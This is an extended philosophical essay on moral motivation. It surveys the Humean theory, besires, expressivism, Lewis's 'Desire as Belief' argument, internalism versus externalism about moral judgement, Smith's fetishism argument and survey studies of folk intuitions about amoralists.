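The most sophisticated argument for the Humean theory rests on a difference between belief and desire. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, recall Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, he has made a shopping mistake that he can't fix by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter" for the margarine, he should change what he wrote.

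Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. Beliefs, like the detective's record, are supposed to fit the world, and a person should give up a belief she finds doesn't fit. Desires are like the shopping list. If the translator wants the client to have his money and he doesn't have it, that is no reason for her to stop wanting it.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, describes the difference in terms of what each state tends to do. The belief that the money has gone back tends to disappear when she sees that it hasn't. The desire for it to go back tends to persist, and to dispose her to send it. He then argues roughly as follows:

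1. To be motivated is to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. Only desires, in the broad sense, are states of that kind.
4. So anyone who is motivated has a desire.

Sobel and Copp reject this way of defining the two states, and exceptions are easy to find. A father may keep believing his son is honest whatever the police show him. A football supporter may stop wanting her team to win the league once it no longer can. Saying instead that beliefs *ought* to fit the world and the world ought to fit desires also seems wrong, because the world ought not to fit a desire for revenge. Most people can see the difference between the shopper and the detective, but philosophers have found it hard to define.

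Even if the definition worked, the argument would prove less than the Humean needs. It would show that a motivated person has a desire, but not where the desire came from. If the translator's belief that keeping the money is wrong produced a desire to return it, without help from any desire she already had, the belief would have been enough to motivate her, and every step of the argument would still be true.

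### Desires that come from beliefs

Thomas Nagel held this view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepted that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do what she is doing, but denied that the desire must be what explains the act. Some desires, like hunger, simply arise, while others come from seeing a reason. For example, a woman whose teeth don't hurt may book a dentist's appointment because she knows that otherwise she will be in pain next month. Nagel thought she sees her future pain as a reason to act now, and that we can say she wants to go to the dentist because this reason has moved her. A Humean would instead explain the act by her present desire for her future comfort. Nagel thought other people's pain can move us in a similar way, once we fully recognise that they are as real as we are.

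Humeans also need reasoning to help produce some desires. The thirsty woman wants a drink, and so comes to want to put coins in a machine, which has no appeal of its own. Smith thinks that practical reason, and not just the desire for the drink, produces the desire to use the machine. But she already wanted the drink, so her reasoning only passed motivation from an end to a means. Nagel needs reasoning to produce motivation where there was none. His example of the dentist's patient is not a clear case of that, because almost everyone already cares about their own future.

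John McDowell makes the more limited claim that only some moral beliefs necessarily motivate, those that belong to a virtuous person's full conception of her situation. She sees the client's loss in light of a whole understanding of how to live, and anyone who sees it that way will want to return the money. An unmoved person may also say that keeping the money is wrong, but McDowell thinks she is unmoved because she doesn't understand the situation as the virtuous person does.

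This view is closer to Plato's than most contemporary views are, and it has a similar difficulty. The woman who changes the subject when asked about the transfer may be able to describe the client's loss as well as anyone. McDowell has to say she is missing something. Unless he can say what it is without mentioning her lack of motivation, no unmoved person could count as evidence against his view. And even if he is right, ordinary moral knowledge would not be enough to motivate, since people can know that theft is wrong without being virtuous.

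Margaret Little defends a view like McDowell's against the direction-of-fit argument. Smith objects that a single state can't be both a belief and a desire, because it would have to both disappear and persist in response to the same perception. Little replies that this follows only if the belief and the desire have the same content. The virtuous translator believes that the money *ought to go back* and desires that it *go back*. Seeing that it hasn't gone back gives her no reason to give up either attitude, so one state could combine them.

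Little's reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that anyone is ever in such a state, which philosophers sometimes call a "besire". Brokensha (2019), in *Beliefs, Desires, & Hybrids*, points out that a besire must not divide into a belief and a desire that can change independently. Yet people who become depressed often seem to keep a moral belief but lose the motivation to act on it. A defender of besires could say that these people have lost the besire and now have an ordinary belief with the same moral content. But that ordinary belief is what most people mean by thinking that something is wrong, and it doesn't motivate the people who are depressed.

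Russ Shafer-Landau appeals to how moral action feels to the person acting. Someone asked why she resisted a strong temptation will say that she believed it was the right thing to do, and won't mention a desire. He also describes a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, can't get interested in her courses, spends a summer working as a carpenter and finds that she loves it. Shafer-Landau thinks that she never wanted to be a lawyer, and that her false belief that she did led her to enrol.

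According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Humeans can explain these cases at least as well. The would-be lawyer may have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or she may really have wanted to please her parents or to have money and prestige. The person who resisted temptation may be wrong about why they acted, as people often are, or may have left out a desire because it was too obvious to mention.

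These answers are reasonable, but examples rarely settle the matter, because whatever someone does, a Humean can find a desire that would explain it and an anti-Humean can find a belief that would. Little thinks the choice between the two views depends on larger theories of agency and responsibility. The law student may also be the wrong kind of example, because even if a belief about her own desires led her to go to law school, that would not show that a belief about right and wrong could motivate her.

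### Judgements that are not beliefs

Non-cognitivists avoid the problem by denying that the translator's judgement is a belief. If judging an act wrong consists at least partly in being against it, they don't have to explain how the judgement produces motivation.

Non-cognitivists disagree about which attitude moral judgements involve. Hare thought moral judgements are prescriptions, similar to commands but universal. Someone who judges it wrong to keep the money tells everyone in relevantly similar circumstances, including herself, not to keep it. He thought that a person who sincerely accepts a command addressed to herself will obey it if she can. Blackburn takes the attitude to be approval or disapproval. Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) treats judgements about what one ought to do as plans. If the translator judges that a colleague ought to return an overpayment, she is planning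 to return it if she is ever in the colleague's position.

Treating moral judgements as plans or commands perhaps ties them too closely to action. The woman who says that she ought to send the money back, but changes the subject when asked when she will, seems to mean what she says. If her judgement were a plan to send it, she would already intend to. Gibbard can say that part of her plans to return the money and part of her doesn't. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't easily describe someone who has simply made up her mind about what she ought to do and isn't going to do it. Blackburn can describe her more easily, because approving of an action is less closely tied to doing it than planning it is.

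A well-known difficulty is that moral sentences behave like statements of fact. Consider this argument:

1. If keeping the money is wrong, helping a friend to keep it is wrong.
2. Keeping the money is wrong.
3. So helping a friend to keep it is wrong.

The argument is obviously valid. But someone can accept the first line without disapproving of keeping the money, because she may think neither act is wrong. If "wrong" expresses disapproval only in the second line, the word seems to change its meaning halfway through. Hare tried to solve the problem with a logic of commands. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn suggested that the first line expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of keeping the money while not disapproving of helping a friend keep it. Critics objected that this would make having that combination a moral failing rather than a mistake in logic.

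The larger problem concerns moral knowledge. Knowing something normally involves believing it, and the belief has to be true. In Brokensha's example, a cyclist gets angry when a bus knocks her down. She might be faking her anger, but it can't be true or false. If moral judgements are like anger, it is hard to see how anybody could know that keeping the money is wrong.

Blackburn replies that talk of truth and knowledge commits us to very little. Saying it is true that keeping the money is wrong just repeats that it is wrong. Saying that the translator *knows* it is wrong is, roughly, sharing her attitude and expressing confidence that nothing she could learn would improve on it. Non-cognitivists can therefore still talk about moral knowledge. A realist thinks that the translator has discovered something that was true whatever anybody felt about it, and then asks whether the discovery moves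 her. Blackburn thinks that her attitude moves her, and that calling it knowledge is a way of endorsing it. So he can explain why someone who "knows" that an act is wrong has some motivation to avoid it, but his explanation doesn't show that an independent truth can motivate anyone.

Cognitivists have problems of their own here. Hills points out that moral judgements also respond to evidence differently from ordinary beliefs. If a knowledgeable person tells you how much a 1% rise in sales tax would raise, you should usually believe her. If she tells you that the rise would be immoral, you will probably ask her why, and many philosophers think you should make up your own mind. Hills doesn't infer that moral judgements are attitudes like desire. She suggests that they may represent the world, and be true or false, but aim at understanding why something is wrong and not merely at knowing that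 it is.

Hybrid expressivists combine the two approaches and think that a moral judgement involves both a belief and a desire-like attitude. On this view, a person who has the belief but lacks the attitude hasn't made a moral judgement, which seems a demanding standard. Brokensha prefers what she calls moral thought pluralism, on which some moral judgements are beliefs and others are attitudes. That fits the way people talk, but pluralists have to explain why two such different states both count as moral judgements. Pluralism also raises the original question again, because the translator may have only the kind of judgement that doesn't motivate.

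### Lewis's "Desire as Belief" argument

David Lewis, who accepted the Humean theory, used mathematics to try to refute an opposing view in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a 1996 sequel. On that view, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good.

Lewis stated the thesis in terms of decision theory, which represents beliefs and desires by numbers. A person's *credence* in a claim is how strongly she believes it, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Lewis put desires on the same scale. Let A be the claim that the £200 goes back to the client, and let G be the claim that A is good. Write C(G) for the translator's credence in G, C(G | A) for her credence in G on the supposition that A is true, and V(A) for how much she desires A. The argument then goes as follows:

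1. Suppose that her desire for A always equals her credence that A is good, so that V(A) = C(G).
2. If she learns that A is true, her credence in G becomes C(G | A). By the same thesis, her desire for A now equals C(G | A).
3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is.
4. So C(G) = C(G | A).

Step 4 means that A and G are probabilistically independent. Learning that the money has gone back must not change how likely the translator thinks it is that its going back is good. That may be true of her today. But the thesis is supposed to hold for every rational person at all times, so A and G must stay independent whatever she learns, and some things she could learn would make them dependent.

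Suppose she doesn't know whether her flatmate has sent the money back, or whether a contract she hasn't read entitles her to keep it. She thinks all four combinations are equally likely. A reliable friend who has seen the bank statement and the contract then tells her only that at least one of A and G is true.

| Does the money go back (A)? | Is its going back good (G)? | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or G" |
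|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

Before her friend spoke, her credence in G was 1/2, and it was also 1/2 on the supposition that the money goes back. Her friend has ruled out the bottom row. G is true in two of the three remaining rows, so her credence in it rises to 2/3. But G is still true in one of the two rows in which the money goes back, so C(G | A) is still 1/2, and A and G are no longer independent.

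According to the thesis, she now desires A to degree 2/3. If she then learned that the money had gone back, her desire would have to fall to 1/2, but under step 3, learning this can't change her desire. So a person who revises her credences in the standard way can't satisfy both the thesis and step 3.

Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it doesn't help to say the desire only *nearly* equals the credence, because the gap can be large. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 10% in A and 10% in G, and the two are independent. When she learns that at least one of them is true, her credence in G rises to about 53%, while her credence in G given A stays at 10%.

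Other philosophers extended Lewis's result. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995), in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, argued that the thesis can be true only of people who have already made up their minds or who don't care either way. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's theorem but thought that anti-Humeans had several ways to avoid its conclusion.

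### Replies to Lewis

An early reply, Price's *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), uses the conditional credence from the start. On this version, the translator's desire for A equals her credence that A is good *on the supposition that A is true*, or V(A) = C(G | A). In the example, this credence is 1/2 both before and after her friend speaks, so the contradiction disappears.

The conditional version gives odd results for some people. Suppose the translator is so conceited that she thinks whatever she does will turn out to be good. She is sure that returning the money is good if she returns it, and that keeping it is good if she keeps it. Her desire for each act should therefore be as strong as possible. Causal decision theory, one of the escapes that Byrne and Hájek mention, avoids this by measuring how good an act would be without treating the act as evidence of its goodness. Her desire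 can then equal her plain credence in G, and step 3 is false. Lewis favoured causal decision theory for choosing between acts, but thought the older theory was right for measuring how desirable a state of affairs is.

Price's version also has a more basic limitation as a reply to Humeans. A person who wanted the money returned only to the extent that this would be good would have exactly the desires his equation requires, but a Humean can describe her as having a standing desire for the good. To disagree with the Humean, Price would have to add that her belief produces the desire by itself, which his equation doesn't imply.

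Hájek and Pettit try to avoid Lewis's conclusion by reinterpreting "good". Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same claim for everybody at all times. Suppose instead that when the translator calls something good, she means that she approves of it. The claim she expresses then changes as her credences and desires change, and it may change in just the way needed to keep her desire and her credence equal. Lewis's proof wouldn't apply, because it compares credences in one fixed claim.

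Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new claim for each state of mind, we can almost always find one whose credence matches the desire, but nothing makes that claim mean that A is objectively good. The reply also has trouble explaining disagreement. If the translator says that returning the money is good and her flatmate says that it isn't, each seems to be reporting on her own attitudes, and both could be correct. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume that their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that someone has gone wrong. That gives the two flatmates a reason to discuss the question, but a moral realist wants a truth that doesn't depend on what either of them approves of.

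They have a better case with "right". On one view of Jackson's three-drug case, the doctor's right choice is the drug with the best prospects given what she believes. Which drug that is depends on her credences, even if the value of curing the patient is entirely objective. So a realist about value could use the same escape for beliefs about which act is right. It would not help with beliefs about what is good in itself, which realists usually regard as more fundamental.

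In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) treat each possibility as a pair of a full set of non-evaluative facts and a full set of evaluative ones. If the translator's credences about the two are independent, learning more non-evaluative facts will never make them dependent, and the thesis and step 3 can both hold. Her friend told her "A or G", which is partly about what is good, so she did not learn a purely non-evaluative fact.

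Bradley and List defend this separation, even though whether an act is good surely depends on the other facts about it. Most of us don't know the correct moral theory, they argue, so we can treat several moral views as possible given the same facts. But people also learn things that bear on both what is good and what the other facts are. The translator might hear that her flatmate, who has excellent moral judgement, has already sent the money back, which would be good evidence that sending it back was the right thing to do.

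Bradley and List think we should give up step 3 in such cases. If the fact that something has happened is evidence about whether it is good, then learning that it has happened may well change how desirable we find it. They give the analogy of an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres. She hopes the scoring rules favour high-jumpers, but if she learned she was about to run an excellent 100 metres, she might hope for the opposite. Lewis's premises conflict only where what happens is correlated with what is good, and in those cases step 3 is hard to believe. This seems to me the most convincing reply, because it doesn't require a special meaning for "good".

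Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that step 3 is inconsistent with the decision theory Lewis used. In that theory, the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will won't excite you much, and once you are certain, it isn't news at all. So desirability generally does change when a person learns that something is true. They add that this needn't change which outcomes are better than others. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis's proof relies on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false.

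Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless reject the thesis in its simple form, for a reason that has little to do with learning. Suppose that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and may drown. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, so your credence is close to 1 and, according to the thesis, so is your desire that she be saved. But you want both of them to be saved about twice as much, so the thesis would require your credence that saving both would be good to be close to 2, and no credence can exceed 1. The thesis could hold only if your credence that it would be good to save Ann were at most about 1/2, or about 1/6 for each friend if six fell overboard.

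The mistake is to treat goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires something to the degree that she *expects* it to be good, weighting each possible degree of goodness by her credence in it. Saving two people can then be twice as desirable as saving one, even if she is certain that both would be good. Broome thinks this proposal is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, as long as claims about value can vary with a person's state of mind.

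A Humean can accept such a close match between desire and belief about the good because Broome's thesis is about rational people. Smith had pointed out in 1987 that Humeans need not deny that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together. They deny only that having the belief guarantees having the desire. If the translator expects a great deal of good to come from returning the money but has no wish to return it, Broome can call her irrational. A Humean can agree, and add that she will keep the money unless she comes to want something else.

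## Does sincere moral judgement always bring some motivation?

Suppose the translator never comes to want anything else. She says that keeping the £200 is wrong and can explain why, but she has no motivation at all to send it back. An externalist can accept that she sincerely thinks it wrong and doesn't care. A judgement internalist has to say either that she doesn't really think it wrong or that she is one of the exceptions his version of the theory allows.

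### Versions of judgement internalism

The simplest version of internalism is unconditional. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues formulate it in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (2011) roughly as follows: necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she has at least some motivation to do it. Internalists usually use "necessarily" to mean that someone with no motivation to avoid an act could not count as judging it wrong, just as someone who had never married could not count as a widow. This is a stronger claim than the prediction that everyone who judges an act wrong will have some motivation to avoid it.

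Taken literally, this formulation is easy to satisfy. If the translator returns the money only because she fears the client's accountant, she has some motivation to do what she judges right, but it does not come from that judgement. Many internalists therefore require the motivation to come from the judgement. Andrew Sneddon objects that people with purely non-moral motives can still make genuine moral judgements without being irrational.

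Few internalists now defend the unconditional claim that sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. A severely depressed man seems able to think that he ought to ring his sister without having any inclination to do it. Conditional internalists allow for this by claiming only that moral judgements motivate anyone who meets a certain condition. Michael Smith's condition is that the person is practically rational, while others, including James Dreier, require that the person is psychologically normal.

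It is hard to state the condition without making the theory empty. The philosopher Adina Roskies points out that if "practically rational" means wanting to do what one judges best, conditional internalism is merely true by definition. Smith's account has more content, since he thinks the irrational person's desires clash with her own beliefs about what she would want under ideal conditions, but it depends on his theory of what moral judgements are about. "Psychologically normal" has a similar problem. If depression and exhaustion count as abnormal only because they stop moral judgements from motivating people, the theory is again nearly empty.

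Some people who are unmoved by their moral judgements also seem rational and healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who thinks she morally ought to work for the sick and the poor, and does so for 20 years. She then decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, but still thinks that she ought to. Deferred internalists can accept this case because they require only that suitably related moral judgements come with motivation, and her own earlier judgements did. Communal internalists hold that a person can make moral judgements only if she belongs to a community in which such judgements generally motivate people.

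| Version | When can someone judge an act wrong and be wholly unmoved? |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | Never |
| Conditional on rationality | When she is practically irrational |
| Conditional on normality | When she is depressed, exhausted or otherwise not functioning normally |
| Deferred, individual | When related judgements of her own have motivated her, perhaps in the past |
| Communal | When moral judgements generally motivate the people around her |
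| Externalism | Whenever she lacks a suitable desire |

The weaker versions are easier to believe, but they imply less about any particular person. If communal internalism is true, the translator could judge acts wrong all her life without ever caring, as long as her neighbours cared.

### The amoralist

David Brink made the amoralist central to the case for externalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). Shields (2016) uses Brink's term "amoralist skepticism" for the idea that someone could make genuine moral judgements without being moved by them at all. People have long asked "Why be moral?", and Brink thinks philosophers should try to answer those who seem to mean it. If unconditional internalism is true, anyone who accepts that an act is wrong, is unmoved, and asks why she should care has misunderstood the word "wrong". Brink thinks this dismisses her question too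 quickly, even if it has a good answer.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's 1999 article "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" has a more detailed example. Virginia has risked her social position to help a victim of political persecution because she thought it was right. She meets Patrick, who could help another victim at no apparent risk, and appeals to his compassion. He wearily tells her that he doesn't want to concern himself with strangers. She then says he has a moral obligation to help. Patrick readily agrees, but says he can't be bothered. When she points out how little he would have to sacrifice, he replies that the sacrifice isn't the issue. Later he shows no regret.

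Virginia might wonder whether Patrick is lying, whether he has misunderstood her, or whether he agrees with her and doesn't care. Svavarsdóttir thinks we should choose among such explanations by looking at the evidence. She thinks internalists bear the burden of proof because they want to rule out the last explanation in advance.

Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, defends the unconditional claim that sincere judgement always brings some motivation, though he applies it to judgements about the best available option rather than moral judgements alone. He objects that describing someone who judges sincerely and has no motivation merely restates externalism. A real counterexample would be a person who understands moral concepts, judges sincerely and completely lacks the motivation to act accordingly. The last condition is especially hard to establish, because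 someone who does nothing may still have a faint inclination that is too weak to make them act or is outweighed by other motives.

This is a fair warning about real people, but it also makes internalism harder to test, because Patrick's behaviour then can't show whether he has a little motivation or none. Patrick is also fictional, so Svavarsdóttir can stipulate that he has none, and the dispute is then over whether her story is consistent.

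Externalists sometimes reply that an amoralist must be possible because we can obviously conceive of one, but people can also seem to imagine impossible things. For example, they can seem to imagine a village barber who shaves all and only the men in the village who don't shave themselves. He is impossible, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't. Nobody has derived such a contradiction from the description of Patrick, which is some evidence that he is possible, but an internalist can say that whether there is one depends on what "judge" means.

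### Does Patrick really think he ought to help?

Internalists can answer that the amoralist is insincere. A criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge remorsefully that he knows what he did was wrong, without believing it. But Patrick, unlike the criminal, has nothing to gain from lying. If he wanted Virginia to leave him alone, he could have told her that strangers' troubles were not his responsibility. An internalist who calls Patrick insincere only because he is unmoved is assuming the point in dispute, that sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation.

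R. M. Hare suggested that a person like Patrick uses moral words in "inverted commas". On this view, when Patrick says that he ought to help, he means only that other people call helping a duty. Some people surely talk like this. For example, a lodger who doesn't care about religion may call it "sinful" to play cards on Sunday in his landlady's house, meaning only that she would think so.

Unlike the charge of insincerity, Hare's suggestion can be tested without asking whether the person is motivated. Suppose Patrick argues that farming animals is wrong and that nearly everyone is mistaken about it. He answers objections and changes his mind on details, but goes on eating bacon without any unease. He can't mean "what other people call wrong", since he knows that most people don't call it wrong. Brink similarly says that an amoralist can recognise something as a real moral demand, and not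 just a conventional one, and still be unmoved. An internalist could reply that Patrick means "what people would call wrong if they reasoned better". But on many realist theories, that is quite close to what everyone else means by "wrong".

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail, because they haven't mastered moral concepts. He compares them to a woman who has been blind from birth but has a device that lets her tell the colours of things by feel. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone else. Some philosophers think she has the concept of red, while others think that having it requires the capacity for the right visual experiences. Smith says her reliable use of the word can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept that she uses it reliably. In the same way, he thinks, an externalist can't show that an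 amoralist makes moral judgements by pointing out how reliably she applies the word "wrong".

The comparison works as a defence, but it doesn't show that the amoralist lacks a concept. We can say without begging the question that the blind woman is missing something, because she has never seen red and doesn't know what it looks like. An internalist needs to find something similar that the amoralist doesn't grasp. It can't be how it feels to want to do right, since that is what is in dispute. Perhaps someone who had never felt guilt or sympathy would have missed something about what wrongness is. But the aid worker who gave up after 20 years has felt both, so she is more like someone who goes blind at 50 and surely still knows what "red" means.

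Internalists could still be right about Patrick, but they need an argument for their view that doesn't begin with cases like his.

### Smith's fetishism argument

Smith offers one. He starts from the fact that people's motivation tends to change when their moral judgements change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Jones thinks abortion is wrong and sometimes joins protests outside a clinic. After long discussions with Thomson, she becomes convinced that it is permissible. We would expect her to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. Smith asks what explains this, and argues roughly as follows:

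1. In good and strong-willed people, motivation reliably follows changes in moral judgement.
2. An internalist can explain this by the nature of moral judgement itself.
3. An externalist has to explain it by some further motive that good people have.
4. This motive must survive the change of mind, so it can't be opposition to abortion or support for it. It can only be a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.
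5. In that case, good people would care about everything else they think right, such as fairness or other people's welfare, only because they want to do what is right.
6. But good people care about these things for their own sake.
7. So externalism gives a false account of good people.

Philosophers call the motive in step 4 a *de dicto* desire to do what is right, meaning a desire to do what is right under that description. Someone who wants to return her client's money because it belongs to him has a *de re* desire to do what is right. She wants to do something that is in fact right, but she may not be thinking about rightness at all. Smith calls having only the *de dicto* desire as one's basic moral motive "a fetish or moral vice". A man who visits his sick friend only because it is right seems to care too little about his friend.

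Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, though the description does fit an unattractive person. David Copp pointed out that a good person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her family. A mother who loves her son and also wants to treat him as she ought isn't a fetishist. Her desire to do right explains why her motives change when her judgements do, but it needn't be the source of everything she cares about.

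Copp also thinks step 4 overlooks other explanations. A good person might be disposed to form an immediate desire to do whatever she believes is right. On this account, when Jones changes her mind about abortion, she acquires new desires without deriving them from a standing desire to do right. Smith could object that this only names the fact that needs explaining. But the same might be said of his own view, since he too explains the change by a disposition, that of a rational person to bring her desires into line with her beliefs about what she would ideally want.

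Svavarsdóttir defends something closer to the motive that Smith attacks. On her view, a good person has a desire to be moral, which includes a concern for what is honest, fair and kind. This desire helps her move from judging that she ought to do something to wanting to do it, but she needn't think "this is the right thing to do" whenever she acts. A desire can also become independent of the one that produced it. Suppose a man starts visiting a lonely neighbour because he thinks he ought to, but six months later he goes because he likes her and knows she looks forward to it. It would be odd to say that his affection is still only a means to being moral.

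Later philosophers have gone further and argued that wanting to do right as such is valuable. Zoë Johnson King, in "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing" (2020), argues that people deserve credit for doing the right thing only if they do it on purpose, and that this requires being motivated by its rightness. If the translator returns the £200 only because she likes her client, she does the right thing, but in a sense by accident. She might also have helped him cheat on his taxes because she likes him. Critics answer that her act is no accident if she responds to what makes it right, such as the fact that the money is his. That seems plausible when the relevant feature is obvious, but less so when she isn't sure which features matter.

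Ron Aboodi argued in 2017 that such uncertainty sometimes calls for a *de dicto* motive. The client once underpaid the translator by £60, so the translator may be unsure whether honesty requires her to return £200 or £140. Concern for the client favours £200, and fairness to herself perhaps favours £140. To spend an evening working out which amount is right, she has to care about getting it right, not just about the things she already believes to be right. A person without that motive would have less reason to reconsider her moral views.

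Even if step 5 were true, Smith's argument wouldn't rule out Patrick. It concerns good and strong-willed people, so at most it supports a conditional form of internalism. Externalists can explain the general pattern with ordinary human motives. Brink mentions sympathy, which may be so deep and widespread that moral motivation is predictable without being necessary. Peter Railton appeals to people's concern with being able to justify their conduct from an impartial standpoint.

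Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, distinguishes moral beliefs from moral intuitions, which he takes to be emotional experiences in which an act seems wrong. A committed utilitarian may believe that a doctor should secretly kill one healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients, even though the killing still seems wrong to the utilitarian. Kauppinen thinks that internalism is true of the intuition and a kind of externalism is true of the belief. He also thinks that when someone's motives change along with her moral beliefs, the correct explanation varies from case to case. The same emotional experience may have caused both changes, she may be rationally responding to her new belief, or she may have a conscientious desire to do what is right. Only the last explanation requires the desire that Smith finds objectionable.

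### What ordinary speakers say about unmoved people

Internalists and externalists both claim that ordinary usage supports them, so some philosophers have asked people who know nothing about the debate. In a 2002 study, Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has hurt and killed people when he wanted to steal their money. John says he knows hurting others is wrong but doesn't care if he does wrong. Most of the students (85%) said John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong.

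In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (2015), Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the study word for word. Only 48% of their 93 online participants said that John understands, as did 50% of 40 American college students. They also criticise the design because the story doesn't say that John has no motivation at all to avoid hurting people, and because participants who want to blame him may be reluctant to say that he doesn't understand what he is doing.

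In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013), Strandberg and Björklund told 176 participants, nearly all of them students, about Anna, who watches a television programme about a famine and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. They asked whether it could be the case that Anna thinks she is morally required to give. In the basic story, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% when the story described her as mentally healthy, 79% as depressed, 60% as apathetic and 42% as a psychopath.

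These results count against conditional internalism, which implies that an apathetic or depressed person might make a moral judgement without any motivation to act on it, but a healthy person can't. Participants were at least as willing to say that the healthy Anna made a moral judgement as to say so of someone apathetic or depressed. The psychopath seems to be a special case. Strandberg and Björklund suspect that participants thought psychopaths couldn't make moral judgements of any kind, perhaps because they lack empathy. In a follow-up aimed at communal internalism, 82 of 101 students said that everyone in a society could think certain acts morally required even if nobody there was ever motivated to do any of them.

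But "could it be the case?" is ambiguous. Someone may say yes because the story doesn't rule it out, just as it doesn't rule out Anna being left-handed. Björnsson and colleagues therefore asked what Anna actually thinks. In their main story, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She classes not taking it as "morally wrong", but has no impulse to take it and feels no guilt. The versions gave different explanations for her indifference, except in one, where she felt some motivation but preferred the colour of the other phone. Each participant then said whether Anna "understands" or "believes" that her choice is morally wrong. The groups ranged from 33 to 88 people.

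| What the story says about Anna | "Understands" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| She struggles with her conscience but takes the phone she prefers | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis has made her listless | 81% | 70% |
| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| It gives no reason for her indifference | 55% | 36% |
| She calls acts "wrong" only because most other people do | 51% | 45% |

So people were more willing to attribute understanding than belief to the unempathetic Anna. To test whether they did this in order to blame her, Björnsson and colleagues wrote one version in which she shoots a hiker and another in which she shoots a motorcycle. If blame were the explanation, more people should have said that Anna understood in the hiker version, but slightly fewer did (58% against 62%).

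Björnsson and colleagues conclude that most people probably have an internalist conception of moral belief. They discount many of the externalist answers because participants credited Anna with a belief almost as often when she merely followed other people's usage (45%) as when she lacked empathy (46%). Many of those who said that the unempathetic Anna "believes" it is wrong may therefore have meant only an inverted-commas belief, a belief about what other people call wrong.

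Their own data give some reason to doubt this. They asked other participants whether Anna *herself thinks* it is morally wrong. Only 20% said so when she merely followed other people's usage, compared with 49% when she lacked empathy. Many people evidently thought that the Anna who lacked empathy had a moral opinion of her own. In the stories, Anna also "classifies" acts as "morally wrong", with the words in quotation marks, which may suggest that she doesn't quite mean it.

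The pattern in the table fits conditional internalism fairly well, because people credited Anna with a belief more often when they knew what had blocked her motivation. But it also fits Svavarsdóttir's 1999 explanation that amoralists puzzle us because we expect anyone who bothers to make moral judgements to have some moral commitment. On her view, the puzzle should fade once we have another explanation for their indifference. An externalist can accept that indifference is good evidence against a moral belief without thinking it rules one out.

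*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* offers another explanation for the split. It distinguishes "thin" belief, which only requires taking something to be true, from "thick" belief, which also involves some emotional endorsement or readiness to act. The researchers asked online participants about people who had lost all motivation to do something. They asked one group whether the person "believes" that he ought to do it, a wording meant to bring out thick belief, and another group whether "at least on some level" he "thinks" so. The first case adapts Michael Stocker's 1979 example of a politician who once worked hard for the poor and now cares only about his family and friends.

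| Person in the story | "Believes" | "At least on some level, thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| Politician who has stopped caring about the poor | 60% | 78% |
| The same, but he won't help even at almost no cost | 46% | 69% |
| Politician who has always served the wealthy | 0% | 6% |
| Worker who now lies about his overtime | 17% | 76% |
| The same, but he knows of no good moral reason to lie | 16% | 55% |
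| Copy editor who no longer corrects comma splices | 65% | 87% |

The copy editor's case is useful because few people think comma splices are immoral. The gap in her case suggests that "believes" can imply some commitment to act, whatever the belief is about. The researchers conclude that internalism is true of thick belief and externalism of thin belief, so the two sides have been arguing over the meaning of "belief".

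The two questions got clearly different answers in every case except that of the politician who had never cared about the poor, but this may not show that there are two kinds of belief. The phrase "at least on some level" encourages people to say yes if they think the liar has mixed feelings or an uneasy conscience, and someone with an uneasy conscience is at least partly moved. The plain word "thinks" also made little difference in the phone study, where 49% said that the unempathetic Anna herself thinks her choice is wrong and 46% said that she believes it. Perhaps "herself" made the question more demanding.

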